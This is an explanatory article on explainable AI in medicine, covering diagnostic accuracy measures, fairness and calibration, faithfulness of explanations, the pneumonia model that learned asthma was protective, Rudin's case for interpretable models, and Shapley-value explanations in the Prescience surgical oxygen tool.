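# Explainable AI in medicine: safety, non-discrimination, quantified uncertainty and explanation

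## The four goals and how explanation is meant to serve them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The earliest AI programs reasoned in logical steps over symbols that a person could read, and Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) recall in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* that these programs could supply a trace of those steps as an explanation. Much of today's medical AI instead uses deep neural networks, which learn a very large set of numerical weights from examples. A physician could read every weight without finding out why the network marked a scan as suspicious. Researchers call such a system a black-box model because the path from input to output is too complex for a person to follow.

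AI products already on the market mark, for example, fractures on X-rays and signs of stroke on brain scans (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI in Healthcare*). The four goals for such systems are that they be safe, work equally well for different groups of patients, report how uncertain each result is, and give reasons for it. People want the reasons partly because they value an explanation in itself and partly to check that a system is safe and fair.

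### Measuring a diagnostic model on 1,000 patients

Judging these goals requires a few measures, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at an emergency department short of breath, and 100 of them have a blood clot in the lung. A model estimates each patient's risk of a clot as a percentage, and the hospital treats every estimate above a chosen threshold as an alarm.

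| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A doctor who has just received an alarm needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half the alarms are false, although the model classifies 89% of patients correctly.

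The positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If only 20 patients in 1,000 had a clot, the model would raise 16 true alarms and 98 false ones at the same sensitivity and specificity, and its positive predictive value would fall to 14%.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, and lowering it catches more clots but raises more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") is calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and if the model assigns the higher risk to the patient with the clot in 81,000 of them, the AUC is 0.90. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

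Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If 50 patients each receive a stated risk of 40%, about 20 of them should turn out to have a clot. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the patients are ranked. If every stated risk were halved, the ranking would not change and the AUC would remain 0.90, but a patient whose real risk is 40% would be given a risk of 20%. A doctor who starts treatment at 30% would then leave that patient untreated.

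### What would count as meeting each goal

The four goals appear throughout current guidance on medical AI. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), published in the BMJ, is a consensus guideline by 117 experts from 50 countries. It recommends 30 practices, most of them under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Each practice passed the final vote with less than 5% disagreement. Non-discrimination and explanation each have their own principle, while safety falls under several and uncertainty estimates come under traceability.

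A safe system does not harm the patients it serves. In the example, those at risk are the 20 patients whose clots the model missed and the 90 who may undergo needless scans or take blood thinners unnecessarily. Good results at the hospital that built the model do not guarantee safety, because the patients or equipment in use may differ from those the model was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. The usual check is external validation, which means testing the model on patients from institutions that had no part in its development. Lekadir and colleagues ask for external validation and then a further test at each site that adopts the tool, since populations, machines and working routines vary. They also want evidence, for instance from a randomised trial, that the tool is useful and does no harm in practice.

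For non-discrimination, the same guideline sets a standard of equal performance across groups, or at least highly similar performance, since perfect equality may be out of reach. Overall figures can hide a failure to meet this standard. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients with clots belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority, and the model detects clots in 70 of the majority patients and 10 of the minority patients. Its sensitivity is 87.5% for the majority and 50% for the minority, but the hospital sees only the overall figure of 80%.

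Equal sensitivity is only one way to measure equality between groups. Another measure on the guideline's list, statistical parity, requires the model to raise alarms for the same share of each group. The two can conflict. If clots are twice as common in one group, a model that never made a mistake would have equal sensitivity in both groups, but it would raise alarms for twice the share of that group and so fail statistical parity. Somebody has to judge which kind of equality matters for the task, because it can't be calculated from a formula.

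Quantified uncertainty is the easiest of the four goals to define. A result of "clot" or "no clot" doesn't distinguish a patient with a 51% probability of a clot from one with a 99% probability, although a doctor might order another scan for the first and treat the second immediately. A system meets the goal when it attaches a probability, a range or a set of possible answers to each result, and when those statements hold at the stated rate among the patients it is used on.

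An explanation succeeds if it helps the recipient judge the AI's output better. A doctor who learns that an alarm was based on a fast pulse and recent surgery can check both against the chart. The intended result is appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The best-known failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites a 2024 World Health Organization warning that large multi-modal models, which handle images as well as text, can encourage automation bias among health professionals. Patients and colleagues also want reasons for a decision, and some laws require them.

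### Explanation as a fallback

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) observes that accuracy is easy to measure, but safety and non-discrimination often cannot be measured completely. Engineers cannot write down every test that a semi-autonomous car ought to pass, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. Similarly, a hospital can count the clots its model has missed so far, but nobody can list in advance every combination of illnesses, drugs and faulty readings that the model will meet. So people fall back on explanation. If a system can give its reasons, a person can judge whether they are sound on the points that no test covered.

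The argument depends on a distinction between uncertainty and incompleteness. A tracking system's estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can compute the size of the likely error and reason with it. They can also quantify the variance caused by small samples and poor sensors. Incompleteness arises when designers leave something out of their statement of the problem, so their calculations do not include the resulting error. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinical system designed to optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Its plans could fail for that reason even if its cholesterol forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

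Discrimination can enter the same way. Developers can protect the groups they thought of and still miss a bias that nobody looked for. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite the gender bias that researchers discovered, after the fact, in word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that language software uses. A stated probability does not help with such an omission, because it is calculated from the same incomplete definition of the problem. People therefore still ask for explanations even where uncertainty estimates are good.

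The same reasoning implies that some systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because they have been studied at length and used in practice, so people trust them despite their imperfections. The 2017 paper's examples include postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. People disagree about whether a thoroughly tested medical tool also qualifies.

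In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2021) accept that explanations can help a person detect and correct a problem, but add that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be fair or robust. Explanations help people catch problems only if the stated reasons match what the model computed and the reader can tell a bad reason from a good one, and neither condition holds automatically.

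### Where explanations come from

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. A bedside points score, for example, assigns points for findings such as recent surgery or a fast pulse, and anyone can retrace the total. Markus and colleagues put logistic regression, rule lists and decision trees in this class, but they caution that size matters, since a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

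A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a second method produces after the model is trained. It is often a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. For images, the equivalent is a heat map, which colours the regions that supposedly mattered most. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Markus and colleagues quote an example from a model of diabetes risk, in which a patient's risk score would have been 0.51 if their two-hour insulin level had been 154.3. They think this form suits medicine because doctors already talk to patients this way.

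Post hoc methods are attractive because they let developers keep whatever model predicts best. Holzinger and colleagues saw an inherent tension in that the most accurate methods are often the least transparent, but they also cited interpretable models that matched the best black boxes on large medical datasets.

Explanations differ in scope as well. A local explanation gives the reasons for a single output, such as why a particular patient set off the alarm. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, such as how predicted risk changes with age across all patients. A doctor at the bedside has little time and wants a local explanation, while a hospital checking the model for discrimination needs a global one and has hours to study it.

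### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should separate two qualities they often conflate. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people. They illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights words in a text to justify its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users perform better with these highlights because sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system arrived at any answer.

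Better performance by users therefore does not prove that an explanation is faithful. People cannot recognise faithfulness by inspection either, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. This is a problem for the fallback argument, because a doctor who approves a plausible but unfaithful explanation has approved reasons the model never used, and may trust the model more as a result.

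Researchers can still test faithfulness indirectly. One method deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes, as it should if those inputs mattered. If the explanation is a simpler model that approximates the black box, researchers can count how often the two give the same prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to pass every such test, because any simplification loses information. They propose that researchers ask how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

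Markus and colleagues treat the faithfulness of inherently interpretable models as guaranteed by design, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg regard it as a claim that needs verification. Jacovi and Goldberg point to attention weights, the numbers by which a language model gives some words more influence than others, which were accepted as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them. How far their warning applies depends largely on what counts as inherently interpretable. It applies fully to attention weights because they are one component of a much larger computation, whereas the visible arithmetic of a points score is the whole model.

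An experiment at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, shows that an explanation of an image can have one of these qualities without another. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) tested two heat-map methods on a lesion detector, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known position. When the researchers changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, the heat maps fluctuated notably even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable. One method, Ablation CAM, switches off parts of the network in turn and records the effect. Its maps overlapped the true lesions better than those of Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's overall activity. This overlap measures plausibility, but a heat map can cover a tumour without showing what the detector relied on.

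Language models make it harder to notice when an explanation does not match what drove the answer, because they give their reasons in fluent prose. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, found that only 19.2% of the symptoms the models cited had driven their answers. Anatomical findings had the highest share of any category, at 31.8%.

### Three levels of evaluation

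Much early work judged explanations by a standard that Doshi-Velez and Kim summed up as "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evidence instead.

Application-grounded evaluation, which tests real users on real tasks, is the most demanding kind. Doctors use the system to diagnose patients, and researchers record whether its explanations help the doctors find more errors or discriminate less. A natural baseline is how much another person's explanation would help. Such studies are slow and expensive.

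Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but it simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. The volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers pick a proxy for clarity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs a model uses, and optimise it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model, though it may also serve for immature methods or where human experiments would be unethical. If no clinician has tried to use a list of rules, its shortness is only weak evidence that it would be useful in the clinic.

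Only studies at the application-grounded level can show whether clinicians rely on AI appropriately, and even these need careful design. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommend comparing clinicians with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. Otherwise, a good result may come from the predictions alone. They also recommend recording how often clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice, and how much time and effort this takes. Opinion surveys are a poor substitute. A review of 51 medical-imaging studies that they discuss found it necessary to separate clinicians' favourable views of explanations from any improvement in their diagnoses.

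The consensus guideline is more cautious about explanation than about the other goals. Lekadir and colleagues "highly recommend" bias evaluation, external testing and proof of clinical usefulness and safety for any tool meant for clinical use, but evaluating its explanations with end users is only "recommended". In an earlier version, also titled *FUTURE-AI*, Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023) advise developers to decide with users at the outset whether a tool needs explanations at all. For example, they consider explanations critical for software that makes a diagnosis but not necessary for software that outlines structures in an image.

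## A pneumonia risk model that learned asthma was protective

In the mid-1990s a research project in the United States tested whether machine learning could help decide which patients with pneumonia to admit to hospital. Hospitals would admit those at high risk of dying and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods tested produced if-then rules, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

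The pattern in the records was real, even though doctors believe asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to choose whom to admit could have sent people with asthma home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

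### Why the neural network never reached patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the data, which came from 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died in hospital. Each record held 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, asthma, blood tests and X-ray results, none of which described treatment.

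The records also included no one treated at home. The researchers therefore had to assume, as they acknowledged, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) gave the same warning about the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Death in hospital was a proxy label for the danger of staying at home, and a bad one for patients with asthma. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because the 4,352 test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same kind of care. A model that treated asthma as protective would have predicted their deaths more accurately than one that did not.

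The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. Caruana and colleagues report that the networks' AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these records, and 0.86 compared with 0.77 on another pneumonia dataset. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) also found that a neural network was the best of 11 models, using data on 2,287 patients, some of whom were treated at home.

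The researchers assumed that the networks, which were trained on the same data, had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have fixed that fault, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without the patients who had it. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what other faults needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have noticed.

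They used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a single weight and adds the results. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but the mistake was visible as a negative weight, which anyone could change to zero or a positive number.

People who knew how hospitals treat asthma recognised the fault in the rules of a different, readable model, without any explanation of the neural network. Reading the rules took work, since the rule-based models in the 1997 study contained 204 rules on average.

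### A risk score made of curves

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a generalized additive model to the same records. This type of model gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves to obtain a patient's risk.

The addition takes place on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% risk of death means odds of 1 to 9, and the natural logarithm of 1/9 is about −2.2. Log-odds can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so a model can keep adding contributions without ever producing a probability below 0% or above 100%. For a patient with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the probability of death p follows from

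log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a baseline, the same for everybody. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs, which can be shown as a coloured grid. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces. A straight line can't represent body temperature well, because both very low and very high temperatures are dangerous.

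The software starts with all the curves flat. It takes one input, such as age, and fits a small decision tree on age alone to reduce the model's current errors. The tree might lower the score of everyone under 66 and raise it for everyone else. The software adds a fraction of that tree to the age curve, moves on to the next input, and cycles through all the inputs many times. Since every tree uses a single input, the trees for age add up to one curve with many small steps.

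Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. Averaging makes the curves less sensitive to which patients happened to be in the sample, and the spread among the 100 versions gives each point on a curve an error bar. The software then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they could remove, and kept ten. Finally, it shifted each curve so that its average across the training patients was zero. A height above zero raises a patient's predicted risk, and a height below zero lowers it.

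Microsoft later released software for this kind of model under the name explainable boosting machine. Caruana and colleagues compared the model, with and without the pairs, to logistic regression and two black-box methods that combine many decision trees. They tested the methods on the pneumonia records and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

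| Model | AUC, pneumonia death | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s, but according to the abstract of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the new model performed as well as the best of them on the pneumonia data. Much of its advantage over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of its curves. When the researchers gave the additive model the age bands and other categories that medical experts had created for logistic regression, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

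### Reading and editing a curve

A clinician reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the contribution to risk on the vertical one. The age curve for pneumonia is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50. It crosses zero around 70, reaches +0.35 at 86 and then levels off. The error bars widen above 90, where there are few patients, so an apparent fall in risk after 100 probably means nothing.

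The effect of a single term is easiest to see in one patient. The numbers below are invented.

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 45 | −0.3 |
| Fast breathing | +0.3 |
| Normal kidney test | −0.2 |
| Asthma | −0.7 |
| Total | −3.1 |

The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−total) converts the total into a probability, here 4.3%. A hospital that treats patients at home when their risk is below 5% would send this patient home. Without the asthma term, the total is −2.4 and the risk is 8.3%, so the hospital would admit the patient.

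To delete the term, the clinician sets the asthma curve to zero. The other curves don't change, and because every curve averages zero, the deletion doesn't bias the model's predictions as a whole. But deletion only removes asthma's effect on the predicted risk. A clinician who thinks asthma is dangerous can instead set the term to a positive value, for example +0.7, which raises this patient's risk to 15%. The right value has to come from medical knowledge or other data, because the records contain no asthma patients who went without hospital care.

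### What the curves revealed and what they left open

The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, and it revealed two more that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive treatment explains these patterns too, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits the curves.

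The heart-rate curve revealed a quirk in the data. The database stored every normal or missing heart rate as zero, so the model had no recorded values to learn from between 40 and 120, the range where most people's heart rates fall.

None of the curves shows a cause. The lower predicted risk for people with asthma could mean that intensive care saves lives, that people who see doctors often have milder pneumonia, or that asthma itself is protective. The researchers chose the first explanation because of what they knew about hospitals. They knew less that could explain the small jumps in the age curve at 67 and 86. The jump at 67 might reflect changes in insurance or activity at retirement, and the one at 86 might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, but Caruana and colleagues could not rule out an artefact of the model.

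Correlated inputs also make a model harder to interpret. If two blood tests always rose and fell together, a model could attribute their effect to the first, to the second, or equally to both, and its predictions would be identical. The pneumonia data contain a milder case, because one of the 46 inputs is the number of other diseases a patient has, which includes asthma. Part of what the model learned about asthma may therefore be in the curve for the number of diseases, where someone inspecting the asthma term would miss it. Retraining without asthma may not remove the problem either, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are correlated with asthma and can partly take its place.

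Very different models can also predict about equally well. The eight models in the 1997 comparison used between 6 and 46 of the findings, yet their error rates were within one percentage point. Cooper and colleagues calculated that distinguishing most of them from logistic regression would take at least tens of thousands of patients, and in some comparisons more than two million. A curve accurately describes its own model, but an equally accurate model may have a different curve, so the curve's details are weak evidence about the disease.

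### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that if a dataset allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. She says developers should look for that model before building a black box and attaching an explanation to it. Her argument makes a readable model likely in many fields, but it doesn't guarantee one in any particular field.

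Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user does not know which ones. It may also match the model's outputs while using different inputs. This objection applies more directly to approximations of a whole model than to methods such as Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among its inputs, but those methods also raise questions about how faithfully they describe the model.

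Complexity also causes practical problems. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 items of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. An algorithm found the list by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

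Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies earn more from secret ones. One proposed remedy would ban black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

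DARPA, the US defence research agency, described the same tension between accuracy and transparency as Holzinger and colleagues when it announced an explainable AI programme in 2016. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for transparency, at least for data whose columns already mean something, and points out that DARPA's chart of the trade-off was not drawn from any data. Understanding a model can even raise accuracy, because it helps people find and correct errors in the data. In Rudin's work on failures in New York's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

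People who accept the trade-off disagree about what to do about it. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) discuss the philosopher Alex John London, who calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some benefit to patients offsets the lost accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy helps patients only if clinicians use the output well, and that clinicians may ignore a system they cannot understand.

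The pneumonia project suggests another reply. Aspirin's effect on pain was observable in the people who took it, whereas the neural network's accuracy measured how well it predicted deaths among patients already in hospital. A model with the asthma error would probably score higher on that measure than a corrected one. London's condition also allows for the project's decision, since keeping people with asthma from being wrongly sent home is the kind of benefit that could offset a loss of 0.02 in AUC.

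Recent results on clinical tables do not show that black-box models reliably outperform interpretable ones. *Prediction hospital mortality for critical illness lung cancer patients with pneumonia* (2026) compared a nomogram, a chart on which a doctor adds up points by hand, with four machine-learning models. On test patients, the nomogram scored 0.763 on the C-index, a measure related to the AUC, and the other models scored between 0.562 and 0.610. Poor tuning may explain part of this suspiciously large gap, because the four models scored only 0.62 to 0.65 even on their training patients, where such flexible methods usually do much better.

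Developers still choose black-box models for tasks similar to that of the 1990s project. *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk* (Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) externally validates a boosted-tree model for pneumonia. The model is meant to identify low-risk patients among those already in hospital, so its task at least matches its data.

An accurate model can still be too large to read in full. The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check one by one. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by their contribution to an individual patient's risk and examined the top six for three patients. This method can explain a single prediction, but it could miss a dangerous term that matters only for a rare group.

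### Images and text

An additive model needs inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as age. Individual pixels are not, because the same tumour can appear anywhere on a scan, so a curve relating risk to the brightness of one pixel would be useless. Modelling pairs of pixels doesn't help much either, because a shape depends on hundreds of pixels together, and an image of a million pixels contains about 500 billion pairs.

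A model with one term per word has a similar problem with text. It gives "asthma" the same contribution in "no history of asthma" and "severe asthma since childhood", although the word should count differently in each. Adding a term for the pair "no" and "asthma" would fix the first phrase, but that term would also wrongly apply to "no fever, severe asthma".

Rudin describes a neural network for images that is designed so that its computation is partly readable. During training, it learns typical parts of each class, such as the head or throat of a particular bird species. It then classifies a new image by adding up how closely parts of the image resemble those examples, and it has been roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks it was adapted from. The user can see which parts the network matched, but the measure of resemblance still comes from a deep network that nobody can read.

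This difficulty did not arise for the pneumonia model because people had already read the X-rays. Its X-ray inputs were yes-or-no entries, such as fluid around the lung or a collapsed lobe, which trained abstracters from the database company MediQual had taken from the patients' medical records.

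## Shapley values in surgical risk and transfusion tools

An additive model is easy to break down because it is a sum of separate terms. Shapley values give a similar list of contributions for a single prediction from any model, even a black box. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues used them in Prescience, a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient is about to run short of oxygen (*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, 2017; published in a journal in 2018).

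Low blood oxygen during surgery can stop the heart or damage the brain. The usual sensor, clipped to a finger, shows a drop only after it has started. The Prescience model estimates the risk that oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower within the next five minutes. It consists of 1,242 decision trees with 3,905 inputs, and Lundberg and colleagues trained and tested it on 53,126 procedures at two hospitals.

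The screen shows the patient's risk as a multiple of the normal odds, and the factors behind it. In one example the odds are 2.4 times normal. A normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75, small breaths by 1.4, a high body mass index (BMI) by 1.9, and everything else by 1.2. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so these factors play the same role as the terms of the additive pneumonia model. But nobody can find them by reading 1,242 trees, so a second method has to calculate them.

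### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Shapley values come from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce them with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To decide what one employee deserves, the company compares its profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, and takes a weighted average of the differences. In a medical model, the inputs take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit. The Shapley value of input i is

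φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. If we reveal the inputs one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value of i is therefore the change in the prediction when i is revealed, averaged over all orders.

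An invented score for oxygen trouble, simple enough to work out by hand, has three yes-or-no inputs: obesity, shallow breathing and sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Every patient starts with 2 points. Obesity adds 4, shallow breathing adds 6, and having both adds a further 12. Sleep apnoea does not affect the score. Half of all patients are obese and half breathe shallowly, and neither condition makes the other more likely.

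A patient with all three conditions scores 24, while the average over all patients is 10. The Shapley values divide the difference of 14 points among the three conditions. If only the patient's obesity is known, the score is 2 plus 4 plus half of 6 plus half of 12, or 15. If only the shallow breathing is known, it is 16. The table shows how much each condition adds for each order in which the conditions can become known.

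| Order of revealing | Obesity | Shallow breathing | Sleep apnoea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity, breathing, apnoea | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Obesity, apnoea, breathing | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Breathing, obesity, apnoea | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Breathing, apnoea, obesity | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Apnoea, obesity, breathing | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Apnoea, breathing, obesity | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The formula gives the same answer with less writing. For obesity it is ⅓ × 5 + ⅙ × 5 + ⅙ × 8 + ⅓ × 8 = 6.5. The order matters because the score includes a 12-point bonus when obesity and shallow breathing are both present. On average this bonus adds 3 points when neither condition is known, 6 once one is known to be present, and 12 once both are. It therefore contributes 3 points to whichever condition is revealed first and 6 to the other, which averages to 4.5 each over all the orders.

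The number of possible sets grows from eight with three inputs to more than a billion with 30, so software has to estimate Shapley values. Lundberg and colleagues grouped related inputs, such as all the measures derived from one sensor, and evaluated only the sets with the largest weights. Their server then needed less than five seconds per explanation.

### Filling in the absent inputs

The calculation above replaced each unknown input with its values among patients in general. Filling in unknown inputs conditionally, using only patients who match what is already known, can give different Shapley values. Suppose that in this invented hospital every obese patient has sleep apnoea and nobody else does. Learning that a patient has apnoea then also shows that the patient is obese, so under the conditional method revealing apnoea first raises the score from 10 to 15, and revealing obesity afterwards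 adds nothing.

| Input | Filled from all patients | Filled conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 6.5 | 3 |
| Shallow breathing | 7.5 | 8 |
| Sleep apnoea | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

The patient and the model have not changed, and both columns add up to 14, but an input that the model ignores now has as large a share as obesity. Chen and colleagues report a real mortality model in which the conditional method gave BMI high importance even though BMI was not an input, because it is correlated with inputs the model did use, such as arm circumference and blood pressure.

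Filling from all patients shows which inputs the model's calculation depends on, so Chen and colleagues recommend it for finding faults in a model. However, it can create impossible patients, for example by combining a very heavy patient's weight with a thin patient's BMI. The conditional method shows which information the prediction reflects, directly or through correlated inputs, and can help detect a model that relies on a protected characteristic through its correlates. It requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, and the accuracy of that estimate is hard to check on real data.

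SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the best-known version of the technique. Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017. Their definition fills in missing values conditionally, based on the patient's known values, but they suggested drawing from all patients as a practical substitute. Prescience uses this substitute, with 20 typical records representing the whole dataset, though an anaesthetist could not tell this from the coloured bars on the screen.

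Supporters of Shapley values often call them the only fair division, citing Shapley's proof that no other method satisfies four conditions at once: the shares add up to the total, inputs with identical effects get identical shares, an input with no effect gets nothing, and when two models are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the separate models. But the proof takes v(S) as given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the many ways of defining v(S) give such different results that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning. Each column in the example satisfies all four conditions under its own definition of v(S).

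### Five anaesthetists and replayed operations

Lundberg and colleagues tested whether Prescience helped by replaying recorded operations to five anaesthetists. The anaesthetists made 198 predictions at the start of operations, about the whole procedure, and 523 during operations, about the next five minutes. Each had the system's help on about half the cases and only the ordinary data on the rest. The researchers swapped the halves between two groups, so every case was judged with and without help, but nobody saw the same case twice. The AUCs were as follows.

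| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists clearly did better with help, but they always received the risk figure and its explanation together, so the study did not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The prediction could account for the whole improvement, since an anaesthetist who copied the system's figure every time would have scored higher than the assisted anaesthetists did on average. When they departed from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. Any help the explanations gave them in catching the system's mistakes was too small to make up for the good advice they rejected.

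The test was also easier than real work because about a third of the moments shown during operations came before a drop in oxygen, and the researchers left out borderline cases. They assumed that anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of these episodes and estimated that Prescience could raise this to 30%, or about 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. The experiment measured predictions rather than episodes prevented.

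Prescience also has a milder form of the problem that made asthma look protective. Anaesthetists act constantly to keep oxygen levels up, so the records show outcomes under that care. A low predicted risk may mean the patient is safe only while the anaesthetist keeps intervening. Lundberg and colleagues could not identify and remove cases where someone had intervened. They hoped the explanations would let anaesthetists recognise when a prediction depended on their own actions, but did not test this.

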